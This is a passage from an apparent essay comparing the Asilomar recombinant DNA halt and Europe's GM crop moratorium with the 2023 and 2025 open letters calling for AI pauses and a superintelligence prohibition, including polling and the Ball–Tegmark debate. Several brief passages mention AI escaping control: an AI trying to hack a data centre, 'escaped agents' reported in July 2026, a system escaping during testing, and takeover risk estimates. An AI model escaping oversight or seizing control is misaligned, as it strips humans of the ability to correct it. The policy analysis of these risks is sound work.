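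On the five questions to put to a demand, the letter is precise about what it forbids and fairly clear about who would decide. It provides for no inspections or penalties. Its exit condition is loose, since scientists were to wait until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards and had reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions", but the meeting set a deadline for everyone to debate it.

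### The Asilomar conference

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They disagreed from the start. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without adopting the restrictions one working group had proposed. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, thought another group's proposals were too lax and wrote a minority report by himself.

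On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence and strict liability. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson, who became NIH director that year, writes that the lawyers' predictions made the participants more determined to reach an agreement of their own.

The organisers drafted a statement overnight. In the morning, an overwhelming majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards. When Berg put the whole statement to a vote, four or five people voted against it. Two of them, Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the original call for a halt.

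Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of risk, each with matching precautions. They recommended strict initial standards that would change as knowledge improved, and the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They would keep some experiments off limits, including work with toxin genes and with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

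### The NIH guidelines

The NIH committee, set up in October 1974, first met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted the conference statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then spent more than a year writing its own guidelines, which the NIH released in June 1976. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that critics had petitioned against an early draft as too weak. According to the abstract of *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* (1976), the final version was stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

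The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through glove ports |

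Three further levels covered the bacteria themselves. EK1 meant K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 and EK3 meant versions of K-12 that scientists had altered, for example by making them sensitive to sunlight and bile, so that the bacteria would probably die if they escaped. Riskier experiments needed higher levels of both kinds.

The rules issued by the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1976) applied to the agency itself, its grantees and its contractors, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for the researchers they funded. The rules were never law. Agencies could enforce them through funding, but not against private companies they didn't fund. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, and none reached the floor of either chamber. Most companies nevertheless chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).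 By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with the NIH.

The NIH then relaxed the rules step by step. At a workshop in 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 the NIH generally lowered the containment required for experiments, exempted the least worrying ones and created a procedure for further changes. About 80% of studies used K-12, and in July 1981 the NIH exempted those too. Also in 1981, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing all punishments. The committee refused, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

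### Why scientists complied

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", although many scientists protested. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this presumably means that there were no known breaches.

The named institution, an NIH committee, is a poor explanation for this compliance. It did not exist for the first two months of the halt and had no rules until the day after Asilomar. Most of the field depended on public money, so researchers may have feared losing their grants if they defied the letter. But its signers did not threaten this, and they addressed scientists in countries where the NIH had little or no power.

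Other features of the case explain it better. The halt lasted only seven months and was narrow enough to leave molecular biologists plenty of other work. Berg, Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who led the field, were among the signers, so others who stopped were not falling behind them. The community was also small enough for much of its elite to meet in a chapel in California.

Biologists also had little to gain from cheating. Fredrickson observes that the main personal reward in science is credit for being first, which requires publishing the evidence. A biologist who secretly did a forbidden experiment would have had to reveal it to benefit. In the two-developer game, this corresponds to a high chance of detection without any inspectors. An AI company's incentives don't restrain it in this way, because it can profit from a training run that it never describes.

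Biology soon lost some of this openness. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered organisms, and the Bayh–Dole Act let universities own inventions from federally funded research. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) argues that the resulting rush of venture capital made researchers stop discussing their work openly, and that the conference probably couldn't be repeated with so much money at stake. If so, the small financial stakes in 1974 were an important reason the moratorium was possible.

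The institutions did more to shape what followed the halt. By February 1975 at least one signer wanted to resume without the proposed restrictions. Without a meeting and a committee to receive its conclusions, laboratories would probably have resumed work one at a time, each with its own idea of adequate precautions. Instead, they had common rules within a day of the vote. This supports the claim that a halt does more if it comes with an institutional design, but gives little support to the claim that a halt needs one to hold.

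A smaller moratorium followed the same course. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month stop to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a review board studied it. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

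### Objections to Asilomar

Critics have two main complaints about Asilomar: that scientists regulated themselves, and that they discussed too little.

Berg drew up the final invitation list for the conference. On the third day the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, which called for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Its signers doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the technology wisely by themselves. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Peterson's membership lists show how few people were involved. Three of the five organisers had signed the Berg letter, and another signer, David Hogness, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the first draft of the NIH guidelines. The NIH committee had no lay members until 1976.

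Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the Asilomar conference reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules for a new technology, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025). An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society likewise argues that Asilomar's legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves, more than its particular rules.

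This is a fair complaint about legitimacy, but wider participation might not have changed the containment rules, since the lay board in Cambridge endorsed nearly the same ones.

The narrow agenda seems to me a more serious failing of the conference than its guest list, and one omission stands out.

The organisers ruled out discussion of biological weapons, saying that a 1972 international convention already covered them. The NIH committee gave the same reason in 1982 when it declined to prohibit using recombinant DNA in such weapons. The Soviet Union had joined the convention, but Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had kept developing biological weapons anyway. The participants therefore took great care over possible accidents but did not address deliberate misuse, which was already under way.

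Campaigners who propose an institution get some influence over who sits on it and what it discusses. This helps if they understand the danger better than anyone else. But an institution built around their worries may reassure the public about hazards it never examines.

### European opposition to modified crops

European activists had questioned GM crops since the 1980s, with little effect on public opinion. Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023) describes how quickly opinion then changed. The first GM crops reached Europe in March 1996, during the mad cow disease crisis, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

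Opponents lobbied national governments, some of which included Green parties, and in 1997 many countries banned crops that the EU had already approved. They also leafleted supermarkets, and by spring 1999 the major chains had dropped GM ingredients. Opponents dug up experimental fields too, often at night and without telling the press, to make research more expensive. Guarding one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

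### A procedure that five countries could block

Since 1990 a company had needed approval before it could sell a GM crop anywhere in the EU. If countries disagreed about an application, ministers voted on it, and larger countries had more votes. Approval required 62 of the 87 votes, so 26 were enough to block it. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which had 30 votes between them, declared that they would suspend new approvals. Under the law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, was supposed to approve a crop itself if the ministers were deadlocked, but it refrained.

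The approval procedure was a veto point, meaning that an existing body could stop a project by refusing permission. Opponents of data centres have since used local zoning boards in the same way. When a technology needs permission, its opponents only have to prevent approval, rather than get a new law written and passed. If GM crops had arrived before 1990, when Europe had almost no rules for them, the same protests would have been much less able to stop them. Harrison draws a similar contrast with the United States, where centralised agencies gave activists fewer opportunities to intervene.

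The procedure was only part of the cause, since the supermarkets acted without it. But Harrison thinks the corporate campaigns mainly reinforced a trend that the national bans had started.

The protesters didn't need to propose a condition for ending the moratorium, because governments set one. The five countries said their suspension would last until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU tightened its law on releasing modified organisms in 2001, founded the European Food Safety Authority in 2002 and passed rules on labelling and tracing in 2003. In May 2004 it approved a GM sweetcorn for import, its first such approval since 1998. Companies had come to favour common European rules because they disliked the patchwork of national ones. The protests don't account for all of this, since mad cow disease did at least as much to bring about the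 food-safety authority.

So the opposition began without a design and one followed, as Elmore's side of the argument predicts. But Europe took more than four years to get from the June 1999 declaration to the labelling rules, while American biologists had guidelines 23 months after their letter. The comparison is rough, because a funding agency can issue guidelines faster than 15 countries can agree on laws. The delay didn't reduce safety, because the halt stayed in place throughout.

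### The World Trade Organization ruling

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay" in handling applications. It also found that several national bans on crops the EU had already approved lacked a proper risk assessment.

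The EU lost because it had left applications to approve GM crops unanswered. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, and it did not object to Europe requiring approval for them. Halting a technology by obstruction has a legal drawback, since a government that refuses an application and gives scientific reasons is in a stronger position than one that stops deciding.

But the ruling came seven years after the moratorium began and two years after approvals had resumed, and it did little to increase planting of the crops. By 2018 European farmers were planting roughly 100,000 hectares of them a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

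### Harrison's lessons for pausing AI

Harrison studied the European protests to see whether protest could bring about a US-led pause in AI within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the GM crop literature and surveyed six historians, then spent another 10 hours on research about social movements.

He found no GM protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups got wide coverage through actions such as occupying Monsanto's headquarters in superhero costumes or undressing at the World Food Summit. They also beat Monsanto, a wealthy opponent that spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998.

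Harrison gives much of the credit to "trigger events", highly publicised shocks that make the public see a problem. Mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep had no logical connection to the safety of GM food, but they changed how people thought about it. He distinguishes these from "warning shots", incidents that cause serious harm or reveal the potential for it. One of his examples is an AI that tries to hack a data centre, and OpenAI's escaped agents did something close to that in July 2026.

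He says that he is less confident about the lessons for AI than about the history, that he has taken part in AI protests, and that he does not ask whether a pause would be desirable. GM crops had little geopolitical importance, and a European government could restrict them without a treaty. Protesters also cannot choose when a trigger event happens. He concluded that a pause would be hard to achieve soon, mainly because it had no allies in government. It has since gained some allies in Congress through the Sanders–Casar bill, but they are not in power.

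Another problem is that Harrison chose a campaign that succeeded. One success shows that small protests can be enough when other conditions are right, but it can't show how often they fail. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) covers more cases, but with only two to four hours of research on each.

### Whether anyone was safer

Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones over ten years without any demonstrated hazard. Containment might have prevented accidents, but the NIH kept loosening the rules after 1978 and still no hazard appeared. This record and the experiments that the NIH funded to measure the risk suggest that the 1974 halt prevented little or no harm from recombinant DNA.

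Asilomar may have prevented more ordinary harm. Fredrickson recalls that biologists had previously handled viruses on open tables and sucked up cultures by mouth, with a cotton plug for protection. The NIH had a building dedicated to scientists who had died of infections they caught at work. The Asilomar statement prohibited pipetting by mouth at every containment level above the lowest, which could have protected people from germs already known to be dangerous.

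GM crops look much the same. Harrison agreed when a commenter objected that Europe had over-regulated them, and said he should perhaps have stated that the scientific consensus is that they are safe. Their environmental record is more mixed, because weeds have evolved resistance to the herbicides farmers spray on many of them. But there is little sign that the moratorium spared Europeans any serious harm, and it kept a useful technology from farmers who wanted it.

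Neither case can settle whether opposition must propose an institution to make people safer, because the safety gain was probably close to zero both with a proposal and without one. The European case does disprove the weaker claim that opposition without a proposal cannot stop a profitable technology.

Evidence also affected the two halts differently. The NIH had a procedure for revising its rules, and it relaxed them as the danger came to seem smaller. European opposition grew out of fears about an unrelated cattle disease, and cultivation of engineered crops there never recovered. If the hazard had been real, Europe's persistence would have been a good thing, and the American system might have been the more worrying of the two, because scientists who wanted to do the experiments had a large part in loosening the rules.

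Leakage mattered less for crops than it would for AI. American farmers planted GM crops that European farmers did not, but if eating GM maize had made people ill, keeping it out of European shops would still have protected Europeans. A country's ban on training dangerous AI systems does not protect it from a system trained abroad.

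## The open letters of 2023 and 2025 and the dispute over vagueness

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs and cited Asilomar as a precedent. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. In October 2025 the Institute published a one-sentence demand to prohibit superintelligence. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, objected that nobody could safely put the demand into practice, which led to a dispute over whether people who call for a prohibition must also explain how it would work.

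### Three texts and five questions

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. People mostly remember its call for laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, but the Institute also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover all the key developers. If the developers did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. In the longer term, the Institute wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, a certification system, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

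The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it and writes a widely read blog on AI, points out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the Center's statement did not call for any particular law or action.

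The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
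| What does it forbid? | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing | Developing superintelligence |
| Who decides what counts? | No answer | Does not apply | No answer |
| How do outsiders check? | The pause must be verifiable, but there is no method | Does not apply | No answer |
| What happens to violators? | A government moratorium if developers will not pause, but no penalty | Does not apply | No answer |
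| When does it end? | After at least six months | Does not apply | On scientific consensus and public support |

The pause letter answers the most questions, but a developer who wanted to comply would still have had to guess which systems it covered, because nobody had a measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, suggested using the amount of computation in a training run but set no threshold. The Institute also expected the work on governance to take longer than six months, so a developer could have paused for the minimum six months and resumed before any of the proposed institutions existed. Like the biologists in 1974, the Institute said more about what should follow the halt than about how to keep it in place.

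The extinction sentence contains no call to stop developing AI, so it is not unspecified opposition. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all signed it, though none had signed the pause letter.

### What followed the 2023 letters

No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, one of the pause letter's best-known signatories, announced his own AI company less than four months after the letter appeared. His signature committed him to nothing, unlike the pledges of the Chinese families who gave up footbinding. The biologists of 1974 could begin by stopping their own experiments, but most people who signed the pause letter had no large training run to stop.

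The Institute believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. If so, they are in the middle range of the two-developer game, where each holds back if it expects the other to. The letter's failure doesn't refute this, because the laboratories may have preferred a joint pause but never expected one. They may also have preferred to race whatever their rivals did.

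The letter's effect on public debate is harder to judge. Within nine days the Institute reported signatures from over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, and intense media coverage. It also thought the letter had added momentum to other efforts. In the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a think tank, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt an ethical framework for AI. But the think tank's president had signed the letter, so its complaint may have had the same causes as the letter rather than resulting from it.

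Later that year Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, a small part of the tracking the Institute had wanted. By then ChatGPT and GPT-4 had brought AI wide press coverage, and no independent study seems to have separated the letter's influence from theirs.

Mowshowitz thinks the letter did harm. He declined to sign it because he considered it deeply flawed, but he was glad at first that it existed. By 2025 he had concluded, "This was a mistake." He believes the letter weakened the effect of the extinction sentence. He also complains that opponents have used it for years to attack anyone who worries about advanced AI, claiming, usually wrongly, that such people must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now.

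This is one observer's impression, and his claim about the extinction sentence looks doubtful, since the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the sentence after the pause letter came out. The letter may even have helped by making the sentence look moderate. His complaint about the club is more convincing, but it is a poor argument against vagueness. The call for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 was the most definite part of the letter and also the easiest to ridicule. Developers trained such systems anyway, no catastrophe followed, and the signatories looked like alarmists. A demand with a threshold and a date can prove premature, and the letter's requests for regulators and auditors did not protect it from this.

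The Institute argued that the letter could "help channel the political will" for institutions that would take longer to build. On that view, the lack of a pause in 2023 matters less than whether legislators later found it easier to act. This is an earlier form of Elmore's argument, and it is hard to test because almost any later law would seem to confirm it.

### Who signed in 2025, and for what

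The 2025 statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it. The Institute's count later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

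They had different reasons for signing. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the Institute's president, described some of them that November in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate published by the podcaster Liron Shapira. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control over AI as a threat to national security. Bannon worried that American workers would come to depend on handouts. Some religious leaders objected to atheists in San Francisco building what sounded like a god.

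The signatories also disagreed about what they were asking for. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) includes comments from several of them. Bengio wrote about what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry thought there was "simply no need" to pursue it. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although the sentence he signed calls for a prohibition. In Sunstein's terms, the signatories agreed on neither the content of their demand nor the reason for it.

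The Trump administration was not persuaded. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before.

### What the polls asked

Alongside the statement, the Institute released a poll that supporters summed up as 64% for the prohibition and 5% for the status quo. The survey's wording makes the contrast less stark. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, explains that 2,000 American adults first read a description of "superhuman AI". The description covered both enormous benefits and extreme risks, and included the claim that such systems could "outmaneuver human organizations".

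The 64% combines two answers. Transformer reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% thought developers should do so only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. The statement would allow development under certain conditions, so strictly speaking only the 34% agree with it, although the 30% would presumably accept it as better than nothing. Even the answer chosen by the 34% didn't mention the scientific consensus and public support that the statement requires.

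The 5% wanted developers to proceed "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Roughly another 11% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes, which also fairly described the status quo. The other side still leads these two groups combined by four to one, 64% to 16%, and the pollsters classed a further 16% as ambiguous. Tegmark counted everyone who did not choose the fastest option, even the undecided, as an opponent of racing when he claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

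The same respondents also rated several policies one at a time, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. But 39% of the group that knew least about AI supported unrestricted development. That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters of unrestricted development alone made up about 6% of all respondents, more than the 5% reported to back the status quo. Some people probably agreed with whatever policy they had just read.

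Other surveys also found that opponents outnumbered supporters. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes a survey in which 63% agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence and 16% disagreed, almost the same split as the Institute's. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% in an Associated Press–NORC survey said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

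Support was lower when pollsters asked about a pause. In a September 2026 survey for Politico, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In surveys soon after the 2023 letter, between 51% and 61% supported pausing some kinds of AI development. The questions differed, so support may not have fallen, but there is no sign that three years of campaigning raised it.

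The most informative survey, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), varied the alternative to a ban. It asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. A ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but a similar ban lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Many people who choose a ban therefore mainly object to having no rules, and they prefer safety standards to a ban when offered the choice.

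But the standards in that question covered preventing AI from evading human control, and 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. At least 48% must have both agreed with this and preferred standards to a ban. These positions are compatible if the standards are strict, since requiring companies to show they can control a system before building it bans the system until one of them can.

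Voters may also prefer demands that name a regulator. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports 68% support and 25% opposition in a September 2026 survey by Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm. Politico's poll found 48% support for a pause alone. The surveys used different samples and wording, and the bill also included a ban on superintelligence, so the gap is weak evidence, though it counts a little against the idea that detail always loses a campaign supporters. However, survey respondents do not have to agree with each other on a draft.

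### Ball's argument, premise by premise

Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Mowshowitz, Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly and thought that any actual policy behind it "would not feel nice to sign". Combined with his remarks in the debate, these objections form an argument with six premises.

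1. A prohibition does nothing until somebody turns it into law.
2. The law would have to define superintelligence, and any definition would also catch systems that people want.
3. Nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it.
4. A ban that lasts until safety is shown must therefore exempt an approved group, which would have a monopoly.
5. Other countries would carry on regardless, so the ban and the monopoly would have to be global.
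6. A global body with that much power would be dangerous in itself.

In the debate, Ball said his fundamental objection was that the terms were vague. He expected that by about 2030 an AI system would have largely solved mathematics, would write code and reason about law better than anyone alive, and would be speeding up AI research, all without posing a threat of takeover. A law that defined superintelligence by ability might forbid such a system. He imagined regulators allowing GPT-6 and then deciding that GPT-7 was too frightening.

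Mowshowitz replies that the loudest critics of the statement do not expect superintelligence in the next few years, so if they are right, a sensible ban would not restrict AI development for now. This is a good reply to Sriram Krishnan, who called the statement a "Stop AI" letter although he did not expect even human-level AI soon. It is a weaker reply to Ball, who expected very capable systems and feared that the law would wrongly treat them as dangerous.

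Simeon, one of the participants, also disputed the claim that safety research requires building the system, because he thought developers could prove it safe first. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could prove this about a superintelligence and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Tegmark cited nuclear reactors, whose designers must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years before they may start construction. But reactor engineers can make that calculation because they understand the physics and have records from earlier reactors. AI developers have no comparable theory. Ball is therefore probably right that some of the evidence must come from building systems, though how much depends on whether weaker systems behave like stronger ones.

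Testing does not require a world monopoly. Simeon noted that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. National agencies license drugs, aircraft and reactors, and each agency licenses many companies. The weakness of this argument is that development can move to countries with looser rules, which matters much more for superintelligence than for drugs.

Tegmark answered that each government has its own reasons to stop. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. As evidence he repeated Musk's story that senior Chinese officials had long faces when Musk gave them this warning in 2023. A second-hand anecdote is weak evidence about Chinese policy. But if Tegmark is right, states would need to verify each other's restraint more than they would need a common authority. The International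 Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material on roughly this basis, and it cannot itself punish anyone.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked why Ball's imagined world body would be worse than doing nothing. Ball's case is weakest on this point. He said in the debate that he feared tyranny more than losing a race to China. But an unrestricted race could also end in tyranny if the first company or state to build superintelligence kept control of it. Ball would have to show that a global regulator is more dangerous than such a race, and he did not do so in the debate.

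### Values first, plans later

Alexander also rejected Ball's starting point. Mowshowitz reports that Alexander defended vague statements of values as a way to create common knowledge that people care about something, after which they can come up with specific plans. The Institute had similarly written in its introduction that the statement aimed "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence.

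Public feeling may matter even before any law exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, recalled colleagues there arguing that they had to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and would not let the company build it. This suggests that some insiders thought public anger would stop OpenAI, though one recollection cannot show that they were right. Kokotajlo agreed that the statement was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

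Tegmark's main analogy was child labour. He argued that people were right to call for a ban on it before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". He made the same argument about child pornography, where a broad consensus had created the political will for experts to settle the definitions. He said he had deliberately left the statement vague so that "brilliant policymakers like you" could do the drafting.

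Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that this was relevant. He seems right about what people may reasonably demand, but ease of implementation is very relevant to whether the demand will make anyone safer. An inspector can see a child at a loom, and a country that bans child labour protects its own children even if its neighbours do nothing. Partial compliance therefore brings partial benefits, but with superintelligence a single violator might cause the whole harm.

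The history of child labour also shows how long drafting can take. Congress passed a federal law against it in 1916, the Supreme Court struck the law down two years later, and Congress did not pass a lasting one until 1938. Each year of delay harmed more children, but Congress could still act the next year. People who fear that superintelligence could permanently take control cannot assume they will get another chance to legislate.

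### "Never" and "until"

Ball accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery. If the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", he wrote, "I would have remained silent". But the "until proven safe" part concerned him because he did not see how existing research could go on under it.

This is partly right. Under a permanent ban, nobody has to test whether superintelligence is safe, so there is no need for an approved group of builders or an official to announce a scientific consensus. Abolitionists wanted this kind of ban on slavery, with no condition for lifting it. A temporary ban requires both safety research and an official to declare that scientists agree, and the Institute had provided for neither. Ball was therefore objecting to the condition for lifting the ban as well as to the missing institution.

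But Ball's other premises apply at least as strongly to a permanent ban. A ban would still need a definition of superintelligence, other countries could still carry on, and someone would have to enforce it forever. Either Ball worried less about unchecked global power than his first post suggested, or he would have read "never" as a moral declaration that nobody would implement soon. His comparison with abolition makes the second explanation more likely. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball was wrong about himself and would have objected anyway, in different words.

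The remark surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the authors added the condition as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. The condition probably did attract others. Bengio, who wrote about how to advance safely toward superintelligence, might not have signed a demand never to build it, and only 30% of the Institute's respondents chose "never". So the one detail the authors added about how the ban would work may have brought in more supporters while giving their best-informed critic something to attack.

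The condition is also hard to apply. The statement doesn't explain who would measure scientific consensus or public buy-in, or how. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both tests. Many technologies have won public acceptance once in use, but the Institute wanted it beforehand. If no technology could pass, the prohibition would be permanent in practice, and Ball's worry about approved research would hardly arise.

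### The debate in November 2025

By the time he debated Ball, Tegmark had a design for a law, which he said would be quite easy to write and need not define superintelligence. An agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Companies would have to produce quantitative evidence that their system would not cause these harms, and independent experts with no financial stake would decide. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case, made "before we launch it", that a system will not overthrow the US government.

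Ball noticed the change and asked whether Tegmark was now proposing a licensing regime instead of a ban. At the end, he remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. Neither of them pursued a further change, from prohibiting development to regulating release. The statement prohibits developing superintelligence, but the FDA decides which drugs companies may sell, and Tegmark spoke mostly of what AI companies may release or launch. Such an agency would never review a system that escaped during testing. At other points, Tegmark said that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence before it can be controlled, which is a much stricter rule. He could support the one-sentence statement without choosing between the two rules.

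He also said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused over a hundred thousand American babies to be born without arms or legs. In fact the FDA had refused to approve it, and most of the roughly 10,000 children it harmed were born in other countries. The FDA's refusal is a better argument for licensing than the story he told.

Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with extreme risks, because the damages could exceed what any company owns and nobody could sue after an extinction. He expected binding standards for AI to develop eventually, from a decade or more of experience. If somebody proposed guarantees about how laboratories evaluate their models, he would be "open to it depending on the specifics". He also said that he would not be particularly concerned about the outcome if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though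 he would not support such a law.

Once there was an institution to discuss, he still objected, now to a domestic regulator rather than a world cartel. He argued that an agency for so general a technology would have very wide powers, and that established industries would use it to block competition. He compared it with the FDA, whose trials are designed on the assumption that a disease is much the same in everyone, which suits personalised treatments badly. He also imagined a board that included union representatives and had to consider jobs as well as safety. It might reject a harmless and useful GPT-7 because it would put people out of work.

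When Ball asked whether that danger was real, Tegmark said "I totally agree" and described the signatories' many motives. This is a drawback of the statement's broad coalition. Bannon and Mullen could sign the same sentence for different reasons, but those differences would matter once somebody had to decide what the agency should consider.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about the size of the danger. Ball put the chance that AI systems take control and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark thought humans had a more than 90% chance of losing control if superintelligence arrived without anything like an FDA for AI. If an agency removed the risk entirely, it would prevent a catastrophe in one case out of 10,000 on Ball's estimate and in more than nine out of ten on Tegmark's. Wording a proposal more precisely could not reconcile these estimates, and a regulator that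 Tegmark considered barely adequate would seem far too expensive to Ball.

In 2026 others drafted bans that specified who would enforce them, and Ball himself signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI down. This order fits Alexander's prediction that plans follow values, but that summer's alarming incidents could explain it just as well.

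## Bans that name an enforcer

Ball had asked what law would enforce a ban on superintelligence. Two groups of opponents have drafted one. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote an international treaty, and Sanders and Casar wrote an American bill. No government has adopted either, so neither has restrained a developer. But anyone can check whether a written text would work, and the response to the bill gives some idea of how detail helps and hurts a campaign.

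### A draft treaty and its forerunner

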